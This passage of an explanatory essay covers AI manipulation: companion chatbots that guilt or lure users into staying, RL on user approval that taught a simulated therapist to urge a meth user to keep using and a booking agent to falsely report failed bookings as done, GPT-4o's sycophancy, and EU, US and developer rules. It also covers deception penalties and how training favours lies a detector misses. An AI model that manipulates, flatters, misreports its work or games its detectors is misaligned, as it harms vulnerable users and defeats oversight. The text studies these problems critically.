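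Errors in the model do more harm when it is used for grades, even though this use looks more innocent because it stays within the school. If Leila knows how to add fractions but slips on her first problem, the estimate falls to 0.22. During practice, she loses a few minutes on problems that are too easy before her next answers correct the estimate. Someone who saw the same figure on a report card would wrongly conclude that she can't add fractions. The Taipei system based its first estimate of a pupil partly on a survey taken before the course. That is a sensible way to choose a first problem, but it is indefensible to let the survey affect a mark.

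Pupils would also behave differently if their practice counted towards their grades. Leila has good reason to show a tutor her muddled working if the tutor uses it only to help her. If every question might lower her grade, she would do better to hide her confusion or get answers elsewhere, and the tutor's model of her would become less accurate. A school can avoid this by basing grades on separate tests that don't draw on the practice record.

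The record could also outlast the agreement that allowed it. A parent who consents for an eleven-year-old has no obvious right to let a university or employer see, ten years later, how often the child gave up on fractions. The company could delete the detailed record when the course ends and let the pupil decide as an adult whether to keep the rest.

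## Companion chatbots and users who are easy to influence

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Its users confide in it and expect it to be on their side. But most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so their makers gain when people stay longer, whether or not it does them good. Many users are deeply involved. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas found that about half of the users of Replika, a popular app, have romantic relationships with their companions.

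### What companions reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the chatbot a last chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps responded to these goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times for each app and classified the replies.

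Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never tried to keep users from leaving. In the other five apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The figure was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 8 per cent of the five apps' replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and about 6 per cent played on fear of missing out by hinting at something the user would want to hear or see.

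In their audit, De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the tactics into the models' instructions or the models learned them in training. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be possessive. A reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm reads like romantic fiction, and a language model could have learned it from such fiction.

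### Why people stayed

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
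| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The last reply produced the paper's headline result, a 14-fold increase in messages, but kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. Some of that gap is unsurprising because, unlike a plain farewell, a promise of "one more thing" invites an answer.

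In the researchers' statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they wrote back briefly to object. In a sample of 250 conversations that had continued, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

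Guilt explained none of the effect, but participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Long-term users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said they felt responsible for their companions' feelings because the companions claimed to need them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that the short experiment underestimates the role of guilt.

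Competition between apps probably won't remove the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated the imaginary company behind it. The plea and the arm-grabbing made them much more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply did the company no more damage than a neutral reply, although people recognised it as somewhat manipulative. The reply is also deceptive if the chatbot has nothing in particular to say, because it gives the user a false reason to stay.

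### Manipulation that nobody designed

A developer can produce a manipulative chatbot just by training it to please people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with simulated users. In one of their settings, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and the training repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot, a small language model that had already had safety training, answered users with problems such as gambling or drinking. It also saw notes on each user's history and character.
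2. A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.
4. They adjusted the chatbot to make answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely.

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for endorsing a harmful wish. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to endorse such wishes. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users gameable, with notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The other 98 per cent rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, giving appropriate answers to the majority and harmful ones to the minority. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*,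 Carroll describes Pedro, a simulated user addicted to methamphetamine, who asked whether to take some to get through the working week. The chatbot told him he needed it and his job depended on it.

The chatbot could learn whom to exploit even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward bad advice. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 per cent of those with the others. A chatbot that exploits a vulnerable group can therefore also harm people it mistakes for members of that group.

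*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, argues that the number of gameable users probably matters more than their share of all users. A model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny part of its training data mentions the city. Similarly, if one user in 10,000 were gameable, a model with 100 million users would still have 10,000 gameable users to learn from.

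### Why the averages looked fine and the fixes fell short

Suppose a chatbot gives terrible advice to every gameable user and good advice to everyone else. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a random check of 50 conversations would find one with bad advice on average, and user ratings would be excellent because the people receiving the bad advice like it. Standard tests also missed the problem in the chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users. It scored about the same as before training on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which don't include the personal details that prompted the harmful answers.

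One of the two main fixes Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of it. But it improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This helped in some settings, but the chatbot could still learn from borderline answers that passed the filter and go on to produce much worse ones. Without the filter, a chatbot booking tickets with a faulty tool had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking people out of making them. It told one user that subtitles at a film festival could be tiring. Carroll compares such fixes to a game of whack-a-mole,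 because training still rewards manipulation after each form of it is removed.

No real person took part, and the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

### Sycophancy and dependence in real use

A few months later, a milder version of the problem reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the behaviour along with other changes. The update did well in offline tests, and people who tried it in a small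 trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was off, but the company released it anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable people. Its behaviour was obvious enough to be noticed quickly, whereas sycophancy confined to a small minority of users might have lasted much longer.

Users' approval remains a poor guide to their interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, but the risks were greater when users were more vulnerable or more attached to the AI.

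In a separate set of conversations rated by users, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often because they already regretted it. A thumbs-up given before the user felt regret would still be counted as positive.

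The best evidence on dependence comes from a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship, with simulated emotion and personal disclosures, and others avoided one.

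At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used these versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more interested in future AI companionship. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most measures, so people may become attached to a companion even if it lacks a detailed model of them.

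Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, there was one more for every 11 people. The relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health.

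### What clicking "agree" can cover

Suppose Ruth installs a companion app a month after her husband's death and accepts its terms of service. If the terms don't mention that the company trains the chatbot to keep people talking, she hasn't agreed to that. Even if the company told her, two problems would remain.

One problem with Ruth's consent is that she gives it before she is attached. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users described becoming dependent after they had confided in a chatbot and received its support. Ruth can't know on the first day whether this will happen to her. That alone doesn't make her consent invalid, since people also start friendships and take up hobbies without knowing how much they will come to care. But it makes her freedom to leave much more important. Each time she says goodbye, she withdraws her agreement to the conversation, and a reply designed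 to stop her interferes with her ability to leave, which is what keeps her original consent valid.

The company can also change the companion after Ruth has become attached to it. De Freitas and colleagues recount that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. If an update made Ruth's companion colder or more demanding, she would be free to quit, but she would lose what she had come to rely on.

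Some people end up with an AI companion without setting out to find one. Sharma and colleagues cite research on an online forum for people with AI partners. Several of these people had begun by using a chatbot for practical tasks, so they hadn't agreed to a relationship at the start.

The traits that make someone easy to exploit can also weaken their ability to consent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that emotional dependence can make people's decisions less free and informed, even if no developer intended it. Lonely or grieving people can still make their own choices, including whether to talk to a chatbot. But they may be less able to refuse when, at midnight, the companion says it will miss them unless they buy a premium subscription.

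If an app can infer that a user depends on it, that inference is also evidence that she may not be agreeing freely. The app's maker can't reasonably use the inference to sell to her and then treat her click as consent. The argument is stronger for children, whom lawmakers often protect separately. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, includes one user's report that a chatbot said it would continue after being told to stop.

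### The case for letting adults choose

Adults often pay to have their emotions stirred, for example by sad films and love songs. Someone who knows a companion is software may still want it to say it missed them. A participant in *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of young adults' views on love between humans and AI, wanted some guidelines but thought too much interference would make these relationships feel unnatural.

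Companions can also help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes earlier research by De Freitas and others in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, largely because users felt heard. Companions are also not necessarily addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting to a companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

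*Living with AI Companions* (2026) is less encouraging, linking sustained use to less contact with people and, in turn, lower well-being. The studies may not conflict, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without improving someone's life over several months. Kirk and colleagues' participants came from the general population and didn't choose their chatbots, so isolated people who seek out a companion might benefit more than those participants did.

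*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of companion chatbot users, "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but also more problematic use. People depend on friends and spouses too, so it would be presumptuous to tell all of these users that they are worse off.

These benefits are a good reason to let adults have companions, but they don't justify obstructing a goodbye. Flourish managed without such tactics, and nothing in the research on loneliness suggests that comfort depends on them. If Ruth enjoys a character who begs her to stay, she could choose that in the app's settings, where the character can't plead with her about it. She could also have the app end the conversation at a set time each night, even if she is still typing.

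## Rules written by lawmakers and AI developers

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI systems sold or used in the EU, bans some manipulation by AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Several large AI developers have written rules for their own models that mostly forbid manipulative methods, whatever the result. A companion chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave may therefore be lawful in the EU but still break the rules of the company whose model it runs on.

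### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices for which nobody may sell or use an AI system. These include manipulating or deceiving anyone (Article 5(1)(a)) and exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" (Article 5(1)(b)). Each ban applies only when several conditions are all met. The European Commission explained these conditions in February 2025 in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which don't bind the courts.

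The first ban applies only to systems that use one of three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, like an image flashed too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament sought to add the other two. The final version also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it could apply to a guilt trip, which the hidden-influence account of manipulation leaves out.

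The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as the simulated therapist did when it encouraged a user to take methamphetamine. But the ban does not apply if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable precautions. It is unclear when a habit learned in training stops being incidental.

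The second ban applies to any technique. It protects children, older people, people with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments, and people in situations such as extreme poverty, unemployment or heavy debt. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, and the same reasoning would probably exclude the grief of Ruth, the widow who installed a companion app. Exploiting a lonely person can still fall under the first ban.

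Both bans require a "material distortion" of behaviour. The first applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The second doesn't require this impairment, since vulnerable people may already be less able to protect themselves. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, a test borrowed from consumer law. When the manipulation is personalised, they may consider a particular individual instead, which matters if a chatbot treats 98 per cent of its users well and exploits the rest.

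The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on someone other than the user. The Commission weighs how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up. The Commission also considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it.

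### Lawful persuasion and consent

The first ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A company may lawfully analyse customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better, but it is manipulating them if it secretly detects their emotions to offer more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself.

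The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This distinction works poorly for bargaining, where even an honest seller gains what the buyer concedes. It would also excuse a tutor that lies to a pupil for her own good.

Consent can make an otherwise suspect method acceptable. In one of the Commission's examples, a program uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. This is not manipulative if users are told what the program does and freely choose it. Therapists may also use subliminal techniques if they follow medical standards and obtain explicit consent. EU law partly answers the question Klenk left open about the health assistant that manipulates a willing user. The user must have agreed to the method itself, and clicking "agree" on general terms of service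 would rarely establish that.

### Three agents under Article 5

A labelled poker bot that studies its opponents' habits is almost certainly lawful, because players have accepted bluffing. A hidden bot on a site that forbids bots deceives players, but losing €20 in an evening isn't significant harm. The ban would probably apply only if the stakes were high or the bot took money from a great many people.

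A gambling site's agent that picks out customers who chase their losses is much more likely to break the law. Some of those customers will be deeply in debt, which the Commission lists as a vulnerable situation. A long-term gambling disorder might also count as a disability. The customers' losses could also be ruinous.

Nadia's agent is trying to sell a piano to Omar. Estimating the most he would pay doesn't breach Article 5, because inference alone doesn't distort anyone's behaviour. Inventing a rival bidder is a deceptive technique and may lead Omar to pay more than he otherwise would, but an extra $50 is not significant harm. Nadia is also a private seller, and the Act's duties on people who use AI systems don't cover purely personal activity, although the company that supplied her agent remains responsible for it.

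A business has less freedom. The Commission warns about insurers that use AI to exploit customers' poverty and charge them more for the same cover. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also prohibits businesses from misleading consumers or using aggressive tactics, whether or not this causes significant harm. A piano shop whose agent invented a rival bidder would probably break that law even if Article 5 did not apply.

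The guidelines describe two companion apps. One uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encouraging addiction-like behaviour and potentially causing harm as serious as suicidal behaviour. The other is human-like and engaging, but it falls outside the ban because it does nothing manipulative that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Many real apps fall between the two. A "one more thing" reply takes up a minute or so of a user's time, which is trivial on its own, so an authority would have to show that such replies, repeated night after night, were likely to do the user serious harm.

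The case would be easier if the user were a child. Childhood counts as a vulnerability, and the European Commission specifically describes systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they keep using them. In its first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission concluded that the most harmful companion and self-help chatbots may already fall under Article 5. It decided to monitor them and gather more evidence before proposing changes.

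### The duty to say that an AI is talking

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that tell people, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is calling the program an "assistant".

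Providers need not disclose what is already obvious, but the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. It covers computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game, where no other person could be taking part, but not a bot in an online game of poker or Diplomacy. A system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it. Under this rule, a program like Cicero could not explain an absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

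The Commission considers one notice at the start insufficient for AI companions and expects periodic reminders, because users may become attached or dependent. Agents that negotiate or buy things must disclose that they are AI and whom they act for. Nadia's agent would have to tell Omar that it represents her. The same rule would stop a shop's friendly assistant from passing as the customer's own adviser.

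The agent would not have to tell Omar that it had estimated his price limit. Article 50 mainly prevents people from mistaking an AI for a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that labeling a chatbot as an AI does little to weaken its influence.

Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. Researchers who repeated the Reddit experiment could try to claim this exemption. If they succeeded, the people they deceived would have to rely on data protection law and research ethics, but the Zurich team had ignored its ethics committee's advice.

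### Penalties and enforcement

Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Article 50, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent, though for small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two figures applies. The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly because its penalties are severe.

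The bans on manipulation and exploitation took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's review. National governments were slow to prepare. As of March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states were on the official list of contact points (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

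The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains two additions to Article 5, which ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* describes new draft guidelines on the bans as complementing the existing ones, so the 2025 guidance on manipulation remains in place.

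Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of enforcement concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not persuasion. For now, the Commission's examples are the main guide to what counts as significant harm from manipulation.

### State laws in the United States

American states have concentrated on disclosure and on preventing suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were human. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York requires similar reminders for users of any age.

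People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue without waiting for a regulator to act (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Mills also lists a Connecticut law on AI companions and reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms within 14 months.

These duties do little about the tactics described in the previous section. Someone who chats for 20 minutes before bed never sees a reminder that appears every three hours, and a user who knows that a companion is software can still find it hard to leave. California legislators considered requiring operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people coming back, but removed the requirement from the bill.

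Two other state laws affect bargaining agents. Since 2025, New York has required businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A shop whose algorithm raised Omar's price after the shop bought details of his bank balance would have to tell him that it had used his personal data, but it could still charge him more. An older California law forbids using a bot that misleads people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It would not cover a bot that disclosed it was a bot but lied about a rival bidder.

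### What developers require of their own models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have. Claude may influence people through evidence and sound argument, and may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's reason. Under the constitution's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

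This test makes sense only if it applies to methods, not to every fact. A poker player can't reveal a bluff during the hand, but she can say beforehand that she will sometimes bluff. Nadia's agent can tell Omar that it won't reveal her lowest price. It could hardly tell him that it had delayed its final offer until he was too anxious to think clearly, because the tactic would stop working.

The constitution also asks Claude to be honest and decent towards people it does not represent. Its standard of honesty is stricter than Rule 4.1, which lets American lawyers misstate a client's price limit. Claude could refuse to state a limit but could not give a false one. The constitution's honesty rules cover only sincere statements, so Claude may lie within a game of Diplomacy that a user has set up. On companionship, Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good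 for them, not out of compulsion.

A written rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic's honesty principles already applied to Claude models when one of them, in the company's own trading experiment, falsely blamed a delay on moving into a new home. Training models to follow such rules is a separate problem.

The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, takes a similar approach. The assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. By default, it must not mislead them. OpenAI also prohibits using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. In October 2025 it added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can switch this rule off.

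Agents often pursue someone else's agenda, as the shopping chatbot that promoted sponsored books did, and the words "of its own" don't cover those cases. The default against misleading people also focuses on the user, so it is less clear how honest an OpenAI model must be with a counterpart.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets levels of capability at which the company must consider stronger safeguards. In September 2025 the company added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. An AI companion that makes people feel guilty about leaving would fall far short of this level. A model that changed millions of votes with a stream of plausible but unreliable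 claims might reach it, even without emotional pressure.

### Harm or means

The EU's ban and the developers' rules sometimes reach opposite conclusions. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It says Article 5 doesn't prohibit the chatbot, because users suffer only temporary discomfort and their health improves. The Commission doesn't mention consent here, as it does in the language-learning example. Claude's constitution would forbid the method unless users had knowingly asked for it, because subliminal influence bypasses people's reason even when it benefits them.

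Suppose a lender's chatbot writes to Marta, who is unemployed and behind on her rent. It tells her truthfully that it works for the lender, that it is writing because one of her payments has just failed, and that she can borrow €500 today at a very high interest rate. It uses no false urgency and answers all her questions accurately. A rule against manipulative means would give little reason to object. Article 5(1)(b) may still apply, because the lender is exploiting her economic situation to get her to take on a debt that will probably harm her. The Commission gives the similar example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas. Developers' rules on manipulation would not require a model to warn Marta against the loan, though a model that followed their separate rules on avoiding harm might do so.

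Looking at effects also helps when a model has learned a harmful habit without recognising it as harmful. A therapist chatbot trained on users' approval might pass its own disclosure test by readily explaining that it was supporting Pedro in what he wanted. An authority could ignore that explanation and examine what had happened to Pedro.

Each set of rules suits the body that wrote it. A government that can fine a company 7 per cent of its turnover has good reason to require proof of serious harm, since otherwise it could punish any exaggerated sales pitch. But it must then wait for evidence that may take months to appear, and ignore small harms unless they accumulate. A developer can forbid a tactic from the first message, before anyone is hurt. But it can also rewrite the rule whenever it likes, and a user whose AI companion breaks the rule has no claim under the constitution or the Model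 Spec.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive methods that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if the consumer loses little. That could cover an AI companion that pressures a user into buying a premium subscription. But the directive applies only to business dealings with consumers, so it would not cover a political campaign's chatbot.

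## How agents could be trained to keep to the limits

A developer can write a rule that allows a model to bluff at cards but not to bluff a customer. Training the model to follow that rule is hard because it must use an inference in one setting but not in another. If it infers that someone is afraid of missing out, it may exploit that fear in a poker game but not when selling them something. Making agents worse at reading people wouldn't solve the problem, because AI tutors also need that skill.

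Reinforcement learning, which developers often use to improve agents, adds to the difficulty because it makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. When the reward is money, points or approval, an agent benefits from using an inference about someone whenever that raises the reward, and it gets no reward for leaving the inference unused. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist learned to encourage addiction in this way.

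Models also deceive when nobody has told them to. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found deception in about 26 per cent of the models' turns in conversations with harmless-looking goals. *The Point of No Return* (2026) collected examples from four reasoning models in settings that included car sales and claims about outside offers during bargaining. In the models' written reasoning, the chance of a deceptive outcome often stayed steady for many sentences and then changed abruptly at one.

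Ordinary training to follow instructions can make an agent more or less misleading, depending on the task. In Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated house sales, a large Llama model misled buyers much more after this training (up from 0.20 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). The same training made the model less misleading when it gave nutrition advice (down from 0.52 to 0.33).

### Measuring the false beliefs an agent causes

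To penalise deception, a developer needs a definition that a computer can apply. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed one in 2023, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. An agent deceives a target about a claim if three conditions hold:

- the agent intentionally causes the target's decision
- the target believes the claim, and it is false
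- the agent does not believe the claim itself

The definition works for programs because it defines belief and intention by behaviour. A target believes a claim if it acts as it would if it had seen that the claim was true, and would act differently if it had seen that the claim was false. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose a different action were that outcome certain to happen anyway.

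Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with an army that can defend or retreat while an enemy decides whether to attack. Nine armies in ten are strong. A weak army gets 1 for retreating and 2 for not being attacked. Because strong armies defend, the enemy attacks only armies that retreat, so a weak army defends too and gets 2. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to influence the enemy, and this counts as deception because the enemy wrongly believes the army is strong.

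A successful bluff in poker would also count as deception. A developer can use the definition to identify when an agent is deceiving someone, but must still decide where to permit it.

Abdulhai and colleagues turned a similar idea into a score for conversations. Their "belief misalignment" measures how much further from the truth a listener is after a conversation of *n* messages from the speaker:

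misalignment = (total error in beliefs afterwards − total error beforehand) / *n*

Suppose Omar thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the soundboard of Nadia's piano is undamaged. The soundboard is cracked, so the correct figure is zero. Nadia's agent truthfully tells him in one message that she has had the piano tuned every year, and his estimate rises to 80 per cent. The misalignment is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A program that only looked for false statements would miss this, because everything the agent said was true.

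The researchers asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, higher than four other measures. The researchers then used belief misalignment as a penalty when training a small Llama model to persuade simulated buyers to view a house.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
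| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Larger Llama, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Small Llama trained to imitate filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Small Llama trained by reinforcement learning with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The penalty worked far better than telling a model to be truthful. Abdulhai and colleagues write that it did not significantly reduce performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. We should expect some loss if the model had been winning viewings by misleading people. Training the model to imitate filtered conversations did not lower the reward and still removed a good part of the misalignment, so a company worried about sales might prefer it.

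These buyers were language models that had no reason to suspect deception, and the estimates of their beliefs also came from a language model. Real people discount what sellers tell them, and may form beliefs the estimator doesn't predict. A model under strong pressure to score well could also learn to mislead people in ways the estimator doesn't detect. The penalty covers only false beliefs, so it would not stop a chatbot from making Dev feel guilty about his father.

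### A price on lying or a ban

A penalty of this kind sets a price on deception, and the price has to be high enough. Suppose Nadia's agent is also selling her piano stool. Honest bargaining brings $50 on average. Inventing a rival buyer brings $58, and raises Omar's belief that there is a rival from 0.2 to 0.7. Since there is no rival, the lie moves him 0.5 further from the truth. If training subtracts λ times that shift, the agent's scores are

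- for honesty, 50
- for the lie, 58 − 0.5λ

The lie scores higher than honesty when λ is below 16 and lower when λ is above 16. It scores 53 when λ is 10 and 48 when λ is 20.

A λ large enough to deter the lie about the stool may be too small for other sales. If the same lie about a grand piano brought an extra $800, λ would have to exceed 1,600, so a penalty set for small sales would permit the lies that cost buyers most. The agent can also find a way to mislead that incurs a smaller penalty. Mentioning "a lot of interest" might bring $53 while raising Omar's belief only to 0.3. With λ at 20, this scores 53 − 2 = 51, which is more than honesty scores, so the agent learns to hint instead of lying outright. λ would have to exceed 30 to deter the hint.

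A flat prohibition avoids this trade-off by ruling out the lie however much reward it would bring. Sahbane and colleagues tested a version called shielding. Training starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a higher-reward one only after a program has checked the new policy in every possible situation and found no deception. This produced the best honest policy in two toy games, but a real conversation has far too many possible situations to check.

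A developer would have to rely on an imperfect detector instead, as Cicero's team did. If the detector caught 65 per cent of invented rivals, a fine of $12.31 for each one caught would be enough to make lying about the stool unprofitable on average. But training would favour whichever lies the detector usually missed, and a larger fine would not discourage lies that were never caught.

It makes sense to ban agents from inventing bidders, and to discourage vaguer kinds of misleading talk with a training penalty that other rewards can outweigh. The ban is enforceable because an inspector can compare a claimed bid with the agent's records. A penalty alone would not be enough for invented bidders, because Omar has not agreed to be lied to whenever the agent is penalized for it in training. A ban on causing any false belief would be too strict, because people misunderstand honest statements too,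 and an agent could comply most easily by saying as little as possible.

### Leaving the person's mind out of the reward

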